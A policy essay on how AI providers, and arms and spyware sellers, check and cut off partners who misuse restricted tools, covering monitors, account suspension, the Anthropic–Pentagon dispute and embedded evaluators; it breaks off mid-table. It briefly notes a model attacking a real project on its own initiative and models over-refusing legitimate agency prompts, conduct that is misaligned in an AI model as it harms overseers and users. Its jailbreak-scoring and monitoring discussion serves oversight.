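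The best remedies in the table make the stolen knowledge less useful instead of trying to take it back. A flaw loses most of its value once everyone has installed the fix. But the provider can help only if it knows what the user found, so it should save the relevant logs before it closes the account or warns the customer.

A user who is cut off loses access to future models, which is the nearest equivalent to an arms buyer losing spare parts. An attacker who kept last year's answers can still use them, but he will gradually fall behind attackers and defenders who have current models. Cutting off access therefore has some effect even on someone who has already copied a great deal, provided he can't get a comparable model elsewhere.

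### A misuse case, day by day

Suppose a provider approves a security firm on day 0. On day 10 one of the firm's employees starts using the model to look for flaws in hospital software that nobody has hired him to test. He finds a new flaw every two days and gets working attack code for each. On day 16 he breaks into a hospital. The provider's monitor flags him on day 20, and a reviewer asks the firm for proof of the client's permission on day 22. The provider closes the account on day 24, after the firm fails to produce any. The provider immediately tells the software's maker about the flaws. The maker takes 30 days to fix them and get the hospitals to install the fixes.

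| Day | What happens | Flaws he holds | What a cut-off on this day would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Misuse begins | 0 | Prevents all of the harm |
| 12 | First working attack | 1 | Prevents later flaws, but not an attack with this one |
| 16 | First break-in | 3 | Prevents four more flaws |
| 20 | Monitor flags him | 5 | Prevents two more flaws |
| 22 | Reviewer contacts the firm | 6 | Prevents one more flaw |
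| 24 | Account closed | 7 | Prevents any further flaws |
| 54 | Hospitals finish installing fixes | 7, all fixed | Not applicable |

After day 12, closing the account can no longer prevent the first break-in, because he already has the code. For every two more days he has access, he gets another way in. These extra ways in matter even though he needs only one to begin, because if hospitals fix one flaw, he can use the next.

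The hospitals remain exposed for 30 days after the cut-off, longer than the 14 days during which he misused the model. Halving the repair time would remove more of that exposure than closing the account on day 20 instead of day 24. The provider can do both, but a program that closes accounts quickly without ever contacting the software's maker would leave much of the danger in place.

If the provider had suspended the account as soon as the monitor flagged it, it would have kept two flaws from him. But if only 1 alert in 12 is real, as in the earlier example, suspending 12 flagged accounts for four days each would stop one abuser and take a combined 44 days of work from eleven honest users. Some of those users may have been protecting hospitals themselves, so whether keeping two hospital flaws from him justifies the lost work depends on what they were doing.

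### Would the provider really do it?

A threat of revocation deters a partner only if the partner believes it. The June episode is strong evidence that Anthropic can switch off a model quickly, but weak evidence that it would choose to, because it acted under a legal order and, according to Sacks, had refused when officials first asked.

Revenue is one reason a provider may hesitate to cut off a partner. Dropping a firm with ten employees loses it very little, but Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, sells access to its models and belongs to Glasswing. Suspending Amazon would be expensive for Anthropic even if the evidence against it were good. Arms exporters face the same problem with their best customers, and the United States approved at least $46 billion in new sales to partners under investigation.

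Another reason is that cutting off access can harm defenders. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes critics who complained that the June order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Defenders could still use Anthropic's other, weaker models. But both a provider and a company guarding a power grid know that suspending the company may make the grid less safe that week.

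Partners can also prepare for a cut-off. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that the June order showed allied countries that they could lose a leading model overnight, which may push them toward building their own models or using ones with freely available weights. Using the sanction too readily could therefore weaken it, because a partner with a good substitute has less to fear from a suspension.

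Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many vetted partners it has suspended, expelled or readmitted, so partners have almost no evidence for judging the threat of losing access. The larger public numbers, such as the 24,000 false accounts in Anthropic's distillation case, concern ordinary access.

### Steps short of a full cut-off

A smaller penalty can deter more than a larger one if the provider is more willing to impose it. Suppose a permanent ban would cost a security firm $10 million, but the provider would impose it in only one out of ten proven cases. The firm's expected loss from a proven violation is then $1 million. If a month's suspension would cost the firm $2 million and the provider would impose it in nine out of ten cases, the expected loss is $1.8 million.

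Providers already have several measures milder than cutting off access. OpenAI's systems can block a single request, slow it down, or send it to a less capable model. A user who loses individual Daybreak access keeps an ordinary ChatGPT account. A provider could also take intermediate steps, such as moving a firm from the attack-testing tier to the defensive one, or switching off one project while it investigates. Commerce's Unverified List is a comparable step for companies that inspectors can't reach.

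| Step | Suitable when | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block or reroute one request | The request looks dangerous but the user has a good record | The user can rephrase it |
| Ask for proof of permission | The request might be legitimate | Gives a guilty user time |
| Switch off one project or key | The problem seems confined to one team, or a key is stolen | Abuse may continue elsewhere in the firm |
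| Move to a lower tier | The firm needs defensive help but has misused attack tools | Honest testing stops too |
| Suspend all restricted access | The danger is severe, or the firm won't cooperate | Defenders may lose an important tool |
| Expel the customer | The provider has established deliberate abuse | The customer has little reason left to cooperate |

The provider also needs to decide, before it is under pressure, how it will judge the severity of a problem. After the June dispute, Anthropic proposed a scoring system for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. It scores each technique by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic promises immediate countermeasures only for the most severe class. The system grades techniques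 rather than partners, but most of its criteria would also help a provider choose between a warning and a suspension.

It is easier to make a suspension both fast and fair if it is temporary and a second person reviews it soon. OpenAI's published procedure for individuals offers less. Someone who loses access to Daybreak over weak security settings receives a notice, fixes the problem, verifies their identity again and reapplies, with no guarantee of approval. Support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

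Even users who lose access through OpenAI's own mistake have no guarantee of getting it back. OpenAI apologized to the individuals affected by its verification fault and admitted the error, but it still reviewed their new applications under the current requirements. Organizations may get better treatment through their account managers, but a freelance defender would have to wait, even during an emergency.

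OpenAI has some reason to keep its checks secret, since explaining them could teach a dishonest applicant how to pass next time. That reason is weaker when it suspends an approved user for something they did. OpenAI could identify the requests that worried it and ask the user to show that their client had permitted them, without explaining how its monitor found them.

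## Can a government customer be held to agreed uses of software?

A supplier can close the account of a security firm that won't show its client's permission. This is harder with a government agency, which can say that its permission is secret and may belong to the same government that regulates the supplier. Spyware companies have for years sold police forces and intelligence services software for breaking into phones, under export licenses and for agreed uses, and they can disconnect a customer who breaks the rules.

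### What NSO Group knew about its customers

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, a program that can take over a phone without its owner touching anything, read the messages on it and switch on its microphone. Israel's defense ministry must license each export. Since December 2021 the ministry has also made foreign buyers of such tools sign an end-user certificate declaring that they will use the tools only against terrorism and serious crime. Under its terms, criticizing a government does not count as terrorism, and a buyer who breaks the terms may be disconnected.

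In a 2021 transparency report, NSO said it had turned down about 15 percent of potential new Pegasus sales over the previous year on human rights grounds. It said it had also disconnected five customers for misuse since 2016, losing more than $100 million in revenue. NSO said it did not operate Pegasus and could not watch customers choose their targets. Customers' contracts required them to hand over their logs if someone alleged misuse.

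Outsiders still found repeated misuse. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked Pegasus to text messages sent to Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. It later documented the targeting of journalists in Mexico and El Salvador, among other countries. In 2021 a group of news organizations obtained a list of about 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected. Amnesty International examined 67 phones from the list and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37. NSO denied any connection to the list. The forensic results are good evidence that customers targeted people who were neither terrorists nor criminals, but they can't show how often this happened, because the journalists chose whose phones to test.

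The best evidence about NSO's control over its product came out in a lawsuit. WhatsApp sued the company in 2019 after finding that someone had used WhatsApp's servers to attack about 1,400 users with Pegasus. In filings unsealed in November 2024, WhatsApp's lawyers cited testimony from NSO's staff to argue that a customer only had to enter a phone number, and NSO's system carried out the remaining steps. The filings also revealed that NSO had by then disconnected ten customers for abuse. NSO maintained that only its customers operated Pegasus and that it never saw the intelligence they collected.

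Both accounts could be true, since a company can control how its software breaks into a phone without reading the data it extracts. But NSO had more power over its customers' choices than "we don't operate it" suggests. It says Pegasus is built so that it can't attack phones with American numbers. Software can easily check a country code, but it has no comparable way to check whether a phone's owner is a drug trafficker or a reporter, so NSO had to rely on its customers' promises about whom they would target.

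NSO also acted on at least one case of misuse while it was happening. In August 2020 an NSO manager asked Cherie Blair, a British lawyer who advised the company, to warn another lawyer in London that someone might have hacked her phone and that of her client, Princess Haya of Jordan. The manager said that NSO had taken steps to stop further access. An English court later found that agents of the princess's former husband, the ruler of Dubai, had carried out the hacking, and NSO ended the customer's contract. Few other Pegasus targets could have been warned this way, because few had a lawyer whom NSO's adviser could call.

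WhatsApp won on liability against NSO Group in December 2024, and a jury awarded it about $168 million in May 2025. That October, Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) puts the final judgment at $4,447,190. The injunction probably matters far more to NSO than the money. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp* reports that the company had warned the judge such an order could "force NSO out of business".

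NSO appealed the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages, and in December 2025 Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*. On June 8, 2026, WhatsApp asked the court to hold NSO in contempt, accusing it of continuing to target WhatsApp users (WhatsApp, 2026).

NSO had tried to end the case much earlier by arguing that a company acting for foreign governments should share their immunity in American courts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains. A victim who can't sue a foreign intelligence service may therefore be able to sue its supplier, which gives the supplier a financial reason to care what its customers do.

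### Paragon's offer to Italy

Paragon Solutions, another Israeli company, presented itself as the responsible alternative to NSO and said it sold its spyware, Graphite, only to democracies. In January 2025 WhatsApp announced that attackers had used Graphite against about 90 of its users, including journalists and activists. Among them were Francesco Cancellato, who edits the Italian news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, who helped found a group that rescues migrants at sea. The Italian government denied that its intelligence services had illegally spied on journalists. In February *The Guardian* reported that Paragon had ended its contract with Italy.

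COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence services, reported in June that the services had used Graphite on Casarini and Caccia with legal authorization. It found no evidence that they had used it on Cancellato.

The committee also reported that each Graphite operator logs in with a name and password, and that every use leaves an entry on a server the customer controls. Paragon can't read these entries, but they are protected from deletion by the customer. This is a sensible design for a secret service, because it preserves evidence without revealing operations to the supplier. Its weakness is that no one else can read the log unless the customer agrees to open it.

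Days after the committee's report, Paragon told the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* that it had offered Italy's government and parliament a way to determine whether anyone had used the system against Cancellato in breach of Italian law and the contract. Paragon said it terminated its Italian contracts when the authorities declined. The government said the two sides had ended the relationship by agreement. Its intelligence department said it had turned down the offer because the proposed check was invasive and incompatible with national security, and because Italy could not verify its scope or method.

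So the two sides disagreed about who ended the relationship, but agreed that Paragon had made the offer and Italy had refused it. Italy's objection has some force, because a company that examines a secret service's targets learns some of its most sensitive information, and Paragon also works for other governments. Host governments have kept American inspectors away from weapons depots for weaker reasons. Still, the refusal meant Paragon had to either keep supplying a customer it couldn't check or stop, the same choice the Commerce Department faces when it can't inspect a factory.

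Unlike Paragon, the parliamentary committee was entitled to see the state's secrets, but it still couldn't settle the matter. A week after its report, Citizen Lab published forensic evidence of Graphite on the iPhones of two journalists, one of whom, Ciro Pellegrino, worked with Cancellato at Fanpage. This is strong evidence that a Graphite customer was interested in the newsroom, but it doesn't show which one. The committee may have been right about the Italian services. If so, the answer would be in the logs of a customer it had no power to question.

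### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In August 2025 *The Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products. In May it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers. The August report was more specific and concerned data on Microsoft's servers, so the company hired outside lawyers for a second review.

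On September 25 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The reviewers had read Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and staff messages. These showed, among other things, how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. The reviewers had not listened to any recordings or opened any of the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers that their content is private.

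Microsoft's approach suggests that a supplier can sometimes enforce a limit on use without reading what the customer stores. Bills and emails can corroborate a detailed allegation, even though they can't show what is in a recording. They would have been much less useful for discovering the problem, because a defense ministry that buys a lot of storage looks like any other large customer. Microsoft needed journalists to uncover it, and their reporting depended on sources inside the company and the Israeli military.

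Microsoft also has a real reason to keep its privacy promise. If it opened one government's files after a newspaper accused that government, every other government would have to assume that Microsoft might open theirs. But the slower method gave the unit time to move the recordings out of the Dutch data center, which *The Guardian* reported it did within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft disabled anything.

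### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic has since had a much larger dispute over the same kind of limit with its own government. The US defense department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. This history comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts.

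Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

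Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake would cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still be wrong. A manufacturer is well placed to judge its product's reliability, but the department saw no reason to accept a supplier's political judgment about surveillance.

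On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the evening of February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal designations under two laws followed in March. No American company had received such a label before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

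The department gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. He wrote that the company wanted a veto over military operations and might disable or alter Claude during one. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post on the ruling, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court link this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use.

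That complaint should worry any supplier that wants to check on a government customer. Asking a contractor how it used the product is about the mildest form of end-use verification, yet the department cited the question as one reason for treating the supplier as a threat.

Anthropic sued over both designations, and the two courts disagreed.

| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
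|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law on national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's views? | Yes | No, it was for refusing a contract term |

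Judge Lin noted that the department had dropped its claim that Anthropic could shut down a deployed model and was now arguing that the company might "poison" a later version. She found no evidence for that fear. She also noted that the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "we are very close here".

In the Washington case, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the broader law does not require a bad motive. It "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

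The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. It lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In the San Francisco case, Axios expected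 the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### What a provider can see on someone else's system

To win in San Francisco, Anthropic had to show that it has little control over Claude Gov. It can't see the department's prompts. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. Once a model is on the department's systems, Anthropic can't access it, change it or shut it down. Lin calls the limits on use "purely contractual", since the company has no technical means of enforcing them.

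These facts were a strong defense against the charge that Anthropic might sabotage a military operation. They also mean that Anthropic would not know if the department broke its promise. To detect mass surveillance, a provider would need access close to the kind that would make a general worry about sabotage.

Anthropic has some influence through training. A model trained to refuse a kind of request will keep refusing it even where Anthropic has no logs and cannot monitor its use. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. But trained refusals depend on what the model can tell from the request. A request to match a million phone records with a million addresses may not show whether the people are Americans or whether a judge has approved the search.

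The department can also test a model for refusals before accepting it. The department and outside cloud companies evaluate each new version of Claude, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests. If a new version refused too much, the department could reject it and keep the old one.

It couldn't keep using the old model forever, though. A deployed Claude model doesn't improve unless it is replaced with a newly trained one. The Washington majority relied on this when it dismissed Anthropic's point that it had no kill switch, saying the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". Anthropic's real power over a customer with its own copy is therefore the ability to withhold the next model. This gives it considerable influence over several years, but none on the day of a violation.

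| Product | What the supplier could see | What it could withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | Logs, if the customer handed them over | The service; NSO disconnected ten customers |
| Graphite | Nothing, unless the customer opened its log | The contract |
| Microsoft's cloud | Bills, storage volumes and correspondence; it chose not to read content | Particular services |
| Claude Gov | No prompts and no risk scores | Future versions |

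A provider can check more of a customer's use when it hosts the model. For example, OpenAI's Daybreak terms for government users prohibit offensive operations, and OpenAI can look for those in any traffic it is allowed to scan. A government is less likely to allow scanning when the work is more secret.

### Who decides, and who checks

The Pentagon argues that an unelected supplier such as Anthropic overrules the president, Congress and the courts when it forbids a lawful use of its software. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by a think tank close to the administration, makes the practical argument that commanders are left unsure what they can rely on when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. The Washington majority also described the prospect of over-restricted models shutting down and causing operations to fail as "deeply sobering",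 according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

This argument is persuasive against a supplier that wants to approve operations as they happen. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's two limits. If so, the arrangement was poorly suited to war, and the department had good reason to reject it. But it was a proposal for making exceptions, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the two limits.

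The argument is weaker against limits that both sides agree on before the contract begins. Governments routinely accept such terms, and one that dislikes them can buy elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made the same point to the appeals court in May. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier, but she ruled that punishing Anthropic was unlawful.

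A "lawful use" requirement also restrains an agency less when its work is secret. A court can rule on surveillance only if somebody brings a case, and people who don't know that an agency is watching them rarely do. This is the best argument for a supplier setting its own limits, which don't depend on a court ruling. But if the same secrecy keeps Anthropic from seeing the prompts, nobody outside the government can check whether the customer is keeping its promise to follow the company's ban on mass surveillance.

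Such a promise still has some value, because government lawyers read contracts and an official asked to break one has a reason to object or to tell an inspector general. The Pentagon behaved as if the limits mattered. It broke with a supplier over two restrictions that the supplier had no technical way to enforce, even though Hegseth had praised the supplier's model for its "exquisite capabilities". The Pentagon may have expected to be bound by the restrictions, or it may have objected on principle to a contractor having any say.

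Anthropic stood to lose a lot of revenue by insisting on its terms. It told the court that reinstating the measures Lin struck down would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. RUSI observes that a company with a supply-chain label has little leverage to refuse the government's next request. A smaller provider, or one without Anthropic's money for lawyers, would probably have signed.

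Some of the disagreement comes from treating the supplier as the only possible inspector. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the logs of an intelligence operation from a company, but the government can still keep those logs and show them to officials whose job is to review secret material. Italy's committee examined its services' use of Graphite without Paragon present. Claude Gov already records risk scores that Anthropic can't read, and an inspector general or the staff of a congressional committee could read them if the contract or the law assigned them that role. However, these inspectors would belong to the same government as the people they were checking, and they might enforce only the law and ignore the supplier's stricter terms.

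## Who chooses the partners and checks the provider?

An AI company that checks its own partners is both the seller and the inspector. Anthropic and OpenAI vet the customers for their restricted models, earn money from them, read whatever logs the contracts allow, and decide whether to suspend anyone. The staff who would have to cut off a large bank work with executives who want to keep it as a customer.

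Providers still have good reasons to catch abuse, since an attack traced to a vetted partner would embarrass them and invite regulation. But these reasons are strongest when outsiders are likely to find out. If only the provider's staff know about a suspicious account, investigating it thoroughly could lose the provider a customer and start a scandal, while quietly closing the file might do it no harm.

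The US government has a similar conflict of interest over weapons. DSCA both manages sales to other governments and runs Golden Sentry, which checks on the buyers. But GAO, which works for Congress and doesn't sell weapons, can examine the records, which is how the public learned that nobody had investigated the missing anti-tank missile. Congress can also hold hearings or block a sale. This oversight is only partly effective, because the State Department has told Congress about very few violations.

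GAO audits federal agencies, so it can't simply ask Anthropic for its file on a suspected security firm. A congressional committee could subpoena the file, but it would first need some reason to think the file existed.

### How the government became involved in choosing partners

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own partners until the summer of 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked AI companies to let the government test their most capable models before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

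On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of "trusted partners" instead of the public. The company said the government had asked for the limited release and knew who the partners were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the delay "bad news".

CNBC then reported on July 17, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to two people familiar with the matter. One person said programs such as Glasswing and Daybreak would now need explicit government approval for their partners. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases, that any testing is voluntary, and that companies alone decide the timing and scope.

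OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the government influenced who got GPT-5.6 first. It is weaker evidence of a formal veto, because a company can tell officials who its partners are without needing permission for each one. The claim about explicit approval comes from an anonymous source. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* presents the approval requirement as fact, but relies on CNBC's report and adds no other source.

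The Center for American Progress argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only, because every company saw what happened to Anthropic in June. This persuasively explains why a company would agree to a request, but it doesn't establish what officials request or whether they review partner lists name by name.

### Gold Eagle

Much of the uncertainty is about Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration announced in mid-July. The Treasury Department hosts it, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Software makers, infrastructure operators and government agencies are supposed to use it to find, rank and fix flaws quickly.

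Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to set up the clearinghouse in voluntary collaboration with industry, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. One aim is to avoid duplicated work. If five companies scan the same widely used program with Mythos, its maintainers may get five reports of each flaw, so it helps if somebody knows who is scanning what.

CNBC's source described a much larger role for the clearinghouse, one that would put the White House in charge of approving which companies can use new models. Coordinating repairs is a different job, but it could grow into approving companies, because an office that knows which companies have the best tools for finding flaws, and which systems most need repair, is well placed to suggest who should get access next. Gold Eagle's published purpose doesn't include approving partners.

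### The unpublished framework

In early August the administration and the leading AI companies agreed on a framework for government review of new models. The White House decided not to publish it, and only a select group of companies knows the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The list of trusted partners who get early access is also secret, as are the thresholds that determine which models the framework covers.

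Citing unnamed sources, Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that a developer can voluntarily hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own staff may have limited access. These controls would help protect the model before launch, but they would not track how a partner used it afterward.

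The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked who had seen it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent. The question about foreign governments has some basis. In early July, *Trump puts allies on notice* (Axios, 2026) reported that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models and was still working with Anthropic on Glasswing.

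The government probably influences who gets the newest models around the time of release, while the companies handle ordinary applications. CNBC's report was about future releases, and both companies have since announced wider access under their own application procedures. Anthropic began accepting individuals in October, and it seems unlikely that the White House reviews every freelance security tester. But outsiders can't confirm this division of roles without seeing the rules.

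### Complaints about unclear criteria

Companies that want to become trusted partners have trouble finding out how. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as perhaps one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America and reports confusion about the program outside the administration. A firm that can't see the criteria doesn't know whether to improve its security, change its planned use or give up.

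Developers also complain that the framework's scope is unclear. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that it covers "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk, but that officials had not clearly defined either term. Smaller laboratories fear that customers will prefer models that appear to have the government's approval. Companies that release their weights aren't sure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

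There are reasonable arguments for involving the government in choosing partners. The State Department already has a watch list for arms exports, and intelligence agencies may know that an applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service even when its business registration looks perfect. Officials also don't lose revenue when they turn a customer away. A provider that wants to refuse an important client might also welcome being able to blame the government.

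But officials have their own conflicts of interest. The administration is fighting Anthropic in court, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against the company, is a vice chair of the White House's AI task force. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and denying it to the Democrats. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but if the list of partners were secret, the Democrats might never learn of the decision.

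Several senators have written to the administration asking for information about the framework. Others want to change who runs it. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on advanced AI, said in a public statement reported by Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, as long as the government has to disclose its reasons and courts can review them.

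Government approval would also leave most of the checking to the provider. Officials might confirm that a security firm is genuine, but the provider would still hold any logs and decide what to do about a suspicious request. If the firm later attacked a hospital, the government, which approved it, and the provider, which monitored it, could each blame the other.

### METR at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). However, Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive information.

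METR's first major report after getting this access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing but can't judge it for themselves.

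That justification would be much weaker for an audit of trusted access. Learning that Anthropic had investigated 40 partners and expelled three wouldn't help a competitor build a better model. Anthropic would have good reason to hide a partner's name or an unfixed flaw, but an auditor could leave those out and still report whether the company had followed up on its alerts.

It is unclear whether METR's job includes such an audit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described embedded evaluators' role as verifying that a company keeps its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess whether models and training methods are safe. Enforcing the rules for vetted partners could fall under "commitments". But METR's November assessment was about research speed, and a team of six can't examine everything.

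Some critics doubt that METR can check Anthropic at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is socially too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

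Gyges wrote this a month before the six evaluators' access was announced. METR's open statement about the redactions is some evidence that it will publish things a company would prefer to keep quiet. The point about authority is harder to answer. GAO has a legal right to see an agency's records, so the State Department couldn't end the audit just because it disliked the questions, whereas METR is at Anthropic by the company's invitation.

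Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Accenture's position is still a little awkward here, because it is one of the approved partners that use OpenAI's restricted models in client work. If it assessed how strictly Anthropic polices its partners, it would be judging rules much like the ones it has to follow.

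### OpenAI's assessors and the White House accord

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behavior or inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. An assessor whose scope covers a model's behavior would have no particular reason to examine a partner's account history.

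The White House accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September, is broader. In December the six companies agreed to dates for carrying it out, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

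These pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors' work, so a company could hire an auditor on time and wait years for the results. None of the five commitments mentions how customers use restricted models or requires an auditor to publish anything. The six companies don't include Amazon or Microsoft, whose cloud services handle some partners' requests. An auditor working for Anthropic might need Amazon's cooperation to examine a partner that uses Mythos through Amazon Bedrock.

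The task force has also told AI companies to report incidents of "rogue behaviour" by models, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That instruction would fit the AISI case, in which a model attacked a real project on its own initiative, better than a case in which a tester deliberately attacked a former employer.

| Arrangement | What it examines | Publication | Redaction | Partners' use of restricted models |
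|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, safety practices and commitments | METR publishes; no veto | Anthropic can remove certain sensitive information | Possibly within its role, but not the subject of its November assessment |
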